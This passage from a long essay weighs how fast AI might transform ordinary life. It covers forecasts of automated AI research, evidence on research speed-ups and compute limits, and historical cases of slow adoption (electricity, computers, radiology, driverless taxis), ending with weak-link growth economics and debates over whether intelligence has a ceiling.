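Kokotajlo's central estimates are a present speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x. The speed-up minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Other inputs give quite different dates:

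| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Threshold | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 |

The 32x threshold is the median in the group's full model, and 1.2x is the upper end of what METR found in a trial. The last row uses the results of Anthropic's staff surveys as reported, except for a correction because the latest model they cover was unusually strong. Raising the threshold by more than half adds only four months to the wait, but a doubling time twice as long doubles it. The doubling time is among the hardest inputs to measure.

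We can also compare these figures with the condition in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. The Epoch index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a five-month doubling corresponds to about six points. At a speed-up of 2x, one more point would add about 6% to coding speed. At 20x it would add about 11%, which is short of the 15% threshold. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the gain at 20x would roughly meet the threshold. The real return would be lower, because coding is only part of research. On Kokotajlo's central numbers, automating coding therefore doesn't look like enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, which fits the importance his group gives to research taste.

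The August revision also added training time. The earlier version let AI benefit from a better algorithm as soon as someone found it, but a company has to train a model with the new algorithm before it gets a better AI. Training time matters little while research takes months, but it matters a lot if research becomes far faster. Suppose the first round of research took six months and each later round took half as long as the one before. Ten rounds would take about a year, or 22 months if each round also needed a month of training, and no round could be shorter than a month. The revised model therefore gives very fast takeoffs a lower probability. Companies might shorten training too, or update an existing model rather than start again, but some delay would remain.

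All of the group's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out government intervention and any decision by the companies to slow down, so they will be too early if either delays development.

### Evidence that AI research is speeding up

The most careful measurements of the speed-up are also the lowest. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers finished items on their to-do lists more slowly with AI than without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described new data suggesting that more recent models materially speed developers up, with estimates between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks these estimates are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to join a study in which they might have to work without it. This problem gets worse as AI gets more useful, so randomised trials may become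 less reliable as measuring the speed-up becomes more important.

People who use AI at work report much larger gains. METR (2026) cites self-reported figures of about 4x from Anthropic and about 2x from METR's own survey of technical workers, and notes that both come with strong warnings about interpretation. Anthropic's employees have reason to think well of their product, but Kokotajlo argues that the trend is still informative. The coding speed-up these employees reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, and unless their bias also grew a lot, much of the increase should be real.

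Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. People write more code when it takes less effort, including code that wasn't worth writing before, so this doesn't mean eight times the progress. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Computing power is scarce in these companies, so this suggests they find the help valuable, although the share may have started near zero.

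AI's research taste also shows some signs of progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models of the previous year. Benchmark results are harder to interpret. METR notes that most tests of AI's ability to improve training algorithms have no human scores for comparison, or only scores for people who worked for 8 or 40 hours. It adds that an AI might do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

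This evidence concerns how fast researchers work, but the short-gap argument depends on AI improving faster, and there is less evidence of that. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People can invent a new kind of model without help from AI, so acceleration alone doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own progress.

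Google DeepMind has given two accounts of its own research that seem to conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end speedup in AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

Yet on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the self-improvement loop runs without people.

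The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps researchers design models, tune them, produce training data and find bugs. That can help a great deal without changing the overall rate of progress, if experiments or computing power still limit it. The four models released in five weeks were also variants, not generations that each built the next. The October report deserves more weight because it covered the whole research process, while the interview concerned a successful run of products. Still, both come from the company itself, and its research could have changed a lot between the time the report's evidence was collected and late November.

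Together, the trials, surveys and output figures suggest that AI speeds up individual researchers by around 2x. That is a large change from early 2025, when AI tools slowed developers down. But doubling a researcher's productivity does not double the rate of progress, and none of these measurements yet shows that AI is causing an acceleration that would continue without more people and chips.

### Limited computing power and slow experiments

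An AI company can run only as many copies of an artificial researcher as its chips allow. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas by training models, and those experiments already use most of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while experiments took the rest. A million new artificial researchers would mostly be waiting to run experiments, and running the researchers themselves would leave fewer chips for those experiments.

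Some ideas can't be tested on a small model because they help only on a large one. Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, shows that much past progress in algorithms came from ideas like this. As an extreme example, suppose capability is $\min(A,T) \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power used for training. If $T$ stays fixed, better algorithms help until $A$ equals $T$ and then do nothing more until the company gets more chips. Chips need buildings and electricity, which depend on people outside the industry. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition in the United States got at least 20 data-centre projects cancelled.

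One reply is that better research taste reduces the number of experiments needed, since a good researcher can learn from one experiment what a mediocre one learns from ten. AI Futures Project also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs more thought and less computation. The supply of chips is also growing quickly. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate how far researchers can substitute for experimental computing power, but their results were inconclusive. The disagreement will probably last until a company tests this directly, for instance by giving randomly chosen teams extra researchers or extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest such an experiment, though they admit it would be expensive.

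Uneven automation could also cause what they call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. For example, training a model might have two necessary steps, each taking half the computation, with AI good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's computation by a factor of a hundred, the total would fall by only about half, and improving the same step further would achieve almost nothing.

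Even a brief period of AI speeding up AI research may be enough to end the gap. It only has to take AI from being demonstrably smarter than people to being able to destabilise the world, and nobody knows how much progress that requires. A modest speed-up would be enough if the answer is a little, but if it is a lot, limits on computing power could lengthen the gap by years.

### Skills that do not carry over

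A different objection accepts that AI may fully automate AI research but denies that this would soon produce superintelligence in other fields. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that most skills require practice, and that an AI improving itself in a data centre can practise only on the problems available there. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The isolated AI would keep raising its test scores and appear to approach superintelligence, but much of the improvement would not carry over to the real world.

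Programming is a special case on this view, because the text of a program is the work itself and the internet holds an enormous amount of it. For most other jobs, the internet holds descriptions, advice and commentary but no record of the steps. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary rather than games. A model trained on every biography of a president may still be unable to work out how to become one. Reed also thinks current training supports this view. One supplier of training exercises says an engineer spends a week on each exercise to correct a single weakness in a leading model, which doesn't look like general intelligence spreading from one field to another.

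The usual reply is that future AI will learn more from fewer examples, as people do. Reed answers that this doesn't help where there are no examples, and that much of the apparent progress in efficiency has come from better data. Another reply is that AI could practise in simulations. But building a good simulation of a market, for example, requires knowing what customers want, and customers often don't know until someone offers them a product. Even in programming, automated tests are a poor guide to what people accept. METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in one popular benchmark.

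The best reply is that an AI wouldn't need to know how to run a company before leaving the data centre if it could learn on the job in a few days. Reed doubts that researchers could develop this ability without a wide range of real problems to test it on, since evolution had such a range. This seems too pessimistic. People can learn quantum physics and accounting, though evolution never selected for either, so a way of learning can work far outside the conditions that produced it. Mathematics, games, science and software also offer a fairly wide range of problems whose answers a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues share some of Reed's doubts, but they allow that a narrowly skilled AI might discover a much more efficient way to learn and so quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

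If Reed is right, superintelligence across all fields can't arrive until companies have put AI to work throughout the economy and collected data from it. Wider use of AI would then help cause further progress, and daily life would probably change before the most powerful systems arrived. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which AI progress accelerates in fields where a computer can check the answer and remains slow elsewhere. AI would solve old problems in mathematics one after another while messier work changed little. For a time, this would create an unusually clear gap between what AI can do and how much it changes ordinary life.

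How long that could last depends on which skills an AI would need to destabilise the world. If it has to command armies, win elections or manage supply chains, its lack of practice would be a serious obstacle. Breaking into computer systems is much closer to programming. An AI can practise it in a data centre against copies of real software and find out at once whether an attack has worked.

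## The case for a long gap: adoption takes decades

However fast AI improves, ordinary life changes only when people use it. The best-known argument that this will be slow is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its abilities keep growing quickly. If they are right, diffusion may not end normal life ($D$) until decades after AI becomes demonstrably smarter than people ($S$), and the gap will be long unless world-destabilising AI ($W$) arrives first.

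In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September restatement of their view, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) admit that the word "normal" misled some readers. They count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean trivial. They reject the picture of AI as something like a new species that will settle its own future. They think powerful technologies have social effects that nobody can foresee, and note that AI companions took most observers by surprise. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be pretty much like 2025.

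Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They found it strange that interest in their essay jumped after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. They had predicted that fast progress would have slow effects, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. By this reasoning, even the Riemann proof shouldn't change their minds. The test of their view is how quickly people change the way they work.

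### From invention to reorganised work

Kapoor and Narayanan divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. The examples in this table come from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method or capability | Large language models | Computing power, cost, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
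| Products built on it | An AI code editor | Making the product reliable, and learning what nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn new skills and change their habits |
| Adaptation | Software personalised to an extreme degree | Changes to organisations, laws and norms that many people must agree on |

Turning an invention into a product is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it could identify sepsis partly from the treatment. Developers find errors like this by using a product on real patients, which they have to do carefully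 and gradually. They may also have to repeat the process in every industry, and sometimes in every firm, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten.

Early adoption depends on people's habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Kapoor and Narayanan cite an estimate that this use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In the restatement they write that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

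That example also shows how quickly such a barrier can fall. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of reasoning models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began switching to one automatically when a question called for it. Use had been low partly because the menu for choosing a model was awkward, and not only because people are slow to change their habits.

Adaptation is the slowest stage, because no single user or company controls it. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Kapoor and Narayanan collected about 50 ways organisations use statistics to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most relied on simple, decades-old methods, largely because officials find complex models harder to check.

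They add that once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses value and people turn to work that machines can't yet do. So even if AI eventually did everything people did for pay in 2025, people might have other jobs by then. Automation has usually gone this way, but it can continue to only if some valuable work remains for people to move to, which believers in AGI deny.

### Electric motors, computers and the J-curve

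Economists call a technology general-purpose if it is useful in most of the economy. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts steam power with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam's contribution to British productivity growth was largest after 1850.

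Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is electricity, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the gains hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly forty years because of how factories were laid out. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Machines had to stand along the shaft, even when the order of the work called for a different layout. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little.

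The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then arrange its machines on one floor in the order of production, and stop one without stopping the others. But this required new buildings, different training and a different way of organizing work, and few owners would tear down a factory that still made money. American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

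Forty years overstates how long reorganisation takes, though. Electricity was expensive at first and unavailable in many places, so owners were partly waiting for the technology itself. Once power was cheap, they moved faster. Between 1909 and 1929, the share of American factory machinery driven by electric motors rose from roughly a quarter to about four-fifths. Those twenty years are the better comparison for AI, which reaches any office with an internet connection as soon as a company releases it.

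The personal computer followed a similar path. IBM released its PC in 1981, 8% of American households had a computer in 1984, and just over half had one in 2000. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up around 1995, then slowed after about a decade.

One study found that generative AI had reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while the personal computer took three years to reach 20%. Kapoor and Narayanan object that a computer cost far more and that many AI users hardly use it, so adoption measured by hours of use might even be slower than the computer's. The point about hours is a good one, but the comparison shouldn't exclude the effect of price, because AI's low price is one reason it may really spread faster.

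In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn compared the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, but they adopted newer ones sooner. This is evidence for a lag between invention and use, but not for a fixed lag of forty years.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, gives one explanation of the delay. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology must also redesign its work and retrain its staff. This is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count its results as output. Measured productivity therefore falls or stagnates at first and rises later, in a J shape.

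Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year, and ten of them spend three years reorganising it around AI. Annual output falls from $10 million to $9 million, and measured productivity drops by 10%, to $90,000 per worker. When the ten return to ordinary work, everyone produces $120,000. Measured productivity then rises by a third, although workers produce only 20% more than they originally did. The firm gave up $3 million of output and now gains $2 million a year, so it breaks even four and a half years after the reorganisation began.

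Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting the hidden investment around computers would put American productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official level. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans suggest in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) that AI may be going through a similar delay. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found some direct evidence of this in 2025. American manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive at first, and the early adopters later did better. But this J-curve makes present figures hard to interpret, because we would see weak productivity growth both if firms were investing heavily in reorganisation and if AI were doing very little.

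### Chess and Go

Nearly three decades after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, people still play chess for a living. But serious players now study with programs far stronger than the world champion, spectators see a computer's evaluation of each move, and tournament organisers search players for hidden devices.

Computers took nineteen years longer to beat a top champion at Go than at chess. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. When Lee retired in 2019, he said that even if he became the best player, there was an entity he could not defeat. Other professionals learned from the programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, partly because they tried more new moves.

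Professional chess and Go players kept their jobs because audiences pay to watch people compete. Most jobs, such as processing insurance claims, have no such audience, so chess and Go are poor evidence that people keep their work once AI outperforms them. They do show how fast adoption can be when nobody needs permission. A Go player could download a strong program, test its advice in the next game, and change lifelong habits within a year or two.

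### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Part of his prediction looked right by 2017, when researchers at Stanford described a program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a small panel of radiologists.

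Radiology jobs did not disappear. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists were among the best-paid doctors in the country, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

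The delay has several causes. Most programs look for one condition, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is there. Programs often do worse on scans from hospitals other than those they were trained on. Radiologists also spend much of their time advising other doctors, supervising scans and talking to patients. Regulators and insurers usually want a doctor to take responsibility for the result. And when scans become quicker to read, doctors order more of them.

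The best evidence on what AI adds comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each scan, and a single radiologist read most of those it rated as lower risk. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to a January 2026 report from the medical news service ecancer.

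The trial began in 2021. Researchers had to wait up to two years after each woman's scan to count the cancers that screening had missed. A more intelligent program could not have shortened that wait, and the software was several years old by the time the results appeared. Even so, it took five years to get from the first patient to strong evidence, much less than the decades Kapoor and Narayanan forecast. The remaining delay depends on how quickly health services act, and in countries short of radiologists, a 44% cut in the work of reading scans is more likely to shorten queues than to eliminate jobs.

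### Driving

Driving is the closest of these cases to AI doing a whole job. Driverless vehicles first completed a long desert course in 2005, and Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares these two decades of work with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars couldn't learn by crashing the way AlphaZero could safely learn by losing millions of games, so Waymo had to move from easy streets to harder ones under supervision.

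Once Waymo's driverless cars could do the job, they spread much faster than electric motors had. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found about 90% fewer injury and damage claims than for human drivers. Passengers needed no training, and no firm had to reorganise.

Even so, most taxi and lorry drivers still have their jobs. Waymo has to buy cars, build depots, test in each city and satisfy local officials. It did not offer freeway rides to the public until late 2025. A single accident can stop a company. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner gave up on robotaxis the following year.

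### Tools and whole jobs

The slow adoption of electric motors and personal computers is evidence only about AI used as a tool. Most of the delay came from people working out how to use them. Radiology software has also been a tool so far, since it does one part of a doctor's job. If AI stays jagged, meaning good at some tasks and bad at others, these are the right comparisons, because workers will have to fit their own work around whatever it can't do.

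Driving and the telephone exchange are better evidence for how AI that can take over a job completely might spread. Around 1890, inventors developed automatic switching, which could do a telephone operator's job. The American telephone company AT&T began installing it widely only after 1917 and did not finish until the late 1970s. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the delay and found that operators' work was tied to almost every other part of the business, from billing to the design of the network. So a technology that can do a whole job may still spread slowly. But AT&T had to build and install heavy equipment in every exchange, while an AI that does office work needs only an account and access to the files.

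Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it differ mainly in their beliefs about how technological change happens. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks they differ mainly over whether AI will be able to do everything a person can do. If it will, displaced workers will have no other jobs to move to. If AI can't yet do a job, companies can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. This is a plausible way to fill the gaps in AI's abilities, but the recordings would have to be made in one industry after another, which is the kind of slow process Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

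### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Unlike any earlier technology, a capable AI could help people adopt it. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI could read a company's documents, watch how staff handle cases, write the software that connects it to the company's systems, and work alongside staff until its results matched theirs. It could also coach the staff who remained. This would remove much of the work in the product and early-adoption stages. If an old firm refused to reorganise, a new one could use AI for most jobs from the start and undercut it.

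In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the best-known reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, the AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become so capable that every claim about what AI can't do is irrelevant. Scott Alexander, who wrote the reply, also disputed that adoption is slow now, pointing to how many professionals already use AI. One reader answered that the adoption that matters is AI agents controlling real processes, and that some organisations still wanted documents signed in pen and faxed four decades after adopting email.

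Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits lie outside the AI, so improving its design can't remove them. Even a brilliant AI can't run large medical experiments on people unless society lets it, and they don't think society should. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI. Much of that use was for tasks like transcribing notes, and the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year. They are also extremely sceptical that AI agents will be drop-in replacements for workers, since a firm will want to test an agent carefully before trusting it. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

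Simple arithmetic shows what the two sides need to establish. Suppose adoption would ordinarily take 30 years, and AI makes a share $f$ of that time pass $s$ times faster. If the steps follow one another, adoption takes

$$t = 30\left[(1-f) + \frac{f}{s}\right] \text{ years.}$$

| Share of the time that AI can speed up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22 years | 21 years |
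| 60% | 14 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 6 years | 3 years |

The share of the adoption process that AI can speed up matters much more than how much AI speeds it up. Kapoor and Narayanan think law, trust and organisational change take up most of the time, which puts them near the top row. AI Futures Project's view requires something like the bottom row. The mammography trial shows that some waiting can't be shortened. But the part AI can't speed up can still shrink, because people can decide to hurry. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year, although vaccines had usually taken about a decade. In spring 2020 the share of paid working days that Americans spent at home rose from about 7% to 60% within weeks. Laptops and video calls had been available for years, but the delay ended as soon as staying the same became worse than changing. Competition from firms run largely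 by AI could put similar pressure on other businesses, but it would put less on courts and schools, which don't lose customers so easily.

In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its AI agents had built a simple operating system for $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the claim because the "single prompt" behind it ran to thousands of lines and Google had not released the code. They still counted it as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. This weakens the case for a slow product stage, at least in software, but is little guide to how long an organisation takes to let agents do the work.

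Kapoor and Narayanan held to their larger thesis that year. Narayanan argued for it again in October on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), called the adoption of generative AI so normal that it was boring. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, the journalist Derek Thompson, a critic of the thesis, accepted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that growth and employment looked as they would with any general-purpose technology, but feared that AI would quickly become dangerous in many fields.

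In their May 2026 reply to Thompson, they base their argument about jobs on slow diffusion, but their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They grant that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. So a company that takes ten years to change how it works may have to defend itself in the first year against attackers using the newest AI.

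## The case that intelligence is not what holds the world back

Even if nearly every firm and household adopted AI, ordinary life might change less than people expect, because the world may not be short of intelligence. Noah Smith explored this possibility in Noahpinion in July 2026, days after an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. He wanted to explain why machines he considers smarter than people had changed so little. For example, long-distance trucking in America employed slightly more people than it had ten years earlier.

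Smith collects several explanations with different consequences. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who writes about science policy, blames institutions and other frictions, which governments could reduce by changing their rules. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, suspects that intelligence has a maximum and that clever people are already fairly near it. In that case, neither reform nor a better model would help much. The investor Clifford Sosin argues that reasoning doesn't produce new facts about complicated things such as bodies and economies. Progress there would depend on how fast people can run experiments.

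### Why better drugs do not mean faster trials

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has speculated that clinical trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo replies that this confuses the chance that a drug works with the time it takes to find out. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, and AI may well lower that rate. But researchers would still have to recruit patients, wait for benefits and side effects to appear, and satisfy regulators. Teslo compares this to London's housing shortage, which persists even though people have known how to build houses for centuries.

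Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, is a good test of this argument, because researchers can already make some of the good predictions that AI is expected to provide. Experiments on rats predict unusually well how a drug will affect human bone, and 83.7% of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, because the cost of proving that a drug works deters investment. A company has to show that its drug prevents fractures, which are fairly rare even among people at high risk. It must therefore enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and spend between $500 million and $1 billion.

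Some of this delay is a political choice. Australia lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee has approved them, and people in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites can start about twice as fast as American ones. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density accepted as a substitute for counting fractures, and according to Teslo, the science was not the obstacle. A change in the law might therefore save more time than an AI that designed perfect drugs, but it could not make a side effect that takes five years to develop appear sooner.

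### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

As with adoption, the steps that AI can't speed up limit the whole process. If AI makes 80% of the work instantaneous, the process becomes five times faster, and at 50% it becomes only twice as fast. In general, if AI makes a share $p$ of the time disappear, the process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

According to Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*, a new drug takes four to seven years of laboratory work, followed by an average of 10.5 years of clinical trials. If AI did all the laboratory work instantly, drug development would take 10.5 years instead of 14.5 to 17.5, which is only 1.4 to 1.7 times faster.

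But this measures how long one drug takes, not how many drugs arrive. If every drug that entered trials worked, instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce ten times as many medicines. Each would still take a decade, so patients would notice little change for the first ten years and a large change after that.

The formula also implies that the last few steps matter most. Automating the first 50% of a process doubles its speed, and so does going from 98% to 99%. As AI takes over one step after another, the results might be modest for years, then very large once it automates the last few.

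### Weak links in the economy

Economists have applied the same reasoning to whole countries. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, observes that the computer on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet income per person in the United States has kept growing at about 2% a year, roughly its average since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Jones calls the steps that hold production back "weak links". Better engines, for example, would not have saved the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because rubber seals failed in cold weather.

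Cheap products don't replace scarce ones either. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* explains that televisions and food have become much cheaper but are poor substitutes for health care and education, so those services have taken a larger share of people's income and their slow improvement has held back growth. Computers are in nearly every workplace, but *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows that information technology has fallen in price so fast that it still accounts for less than 5% of American output.

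Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put this into a formula. They treat the economy as a large set of tasks and use a number, $\sigma$, for how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If $\sigma$ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share $s$ of the economy, while everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

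$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula is the same as the simple arithmetic above. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3, which makes weak links matter more. The table shows how many times larger the economy becomes for three values of $\sigma$.

| Share of the economy that AI does infinitely well | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
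|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all paid work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 5 | 125 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

They use the 33% row to represent automating all thinking work. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, an unlimited free supply of that work would make the economy only 19% larger, about as much as it normally grows in nine years. Even at 95%, output would be only 3.6 times as large. Over 25 years, that is growth of just over 5% a year, around the loose threshold for a normal life. But as the share approaches 100%, output grows without limit for every value of $\sigma$ in the table.

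The figures are low partly because the formula keeps the same people doing the remaining tasks. If AI did all the accounting, some accountants could become nurses or electricians, which would make that work less scarce. The formula also leaves out any better machines AI might invent for the tasks it can't do itself, so Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research, and research then speeds up automation.

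The simulation runs at two speeds. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast version starts at 4.2% growth in 2020, about twice the usual rate. Actual growth has been slower than this version projects, so its dates are better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

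In the slower simulation, people couldn't tell from growth figures for 75 years whether machines will eventually do everything. Growth eventually explodes if they will, but if 3% of tasks always need a person, it falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. Their examples of work that people seem likely to keep for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping someone with dementia through a confused night.

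They also estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, the American private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the gain came from using machines for more tasks, rather than from improving the machines at tasks they already did. By this reasoning, an AI that became passable at plumbing would add more to the economy than one that became even better at mathematics. The estimate is rough, though, because they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

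People who expect rapid change mostly object that these models automate the remaining tasks too slowly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones presented, because it expects automation to come much sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes the dispute largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. In support of this explanation, a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve.

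### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Chollet's claim is more radical because it would hold even without regulators or slow factories. He describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio", roughly how efficiently a mind turns information into useful ability, and such a ratio has a best possible value. Making a mind more intelligent is then like making a ball rounder, which achieves little once the ball is nearly perfect. He accepts that individual people are not at the limit and that machines have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

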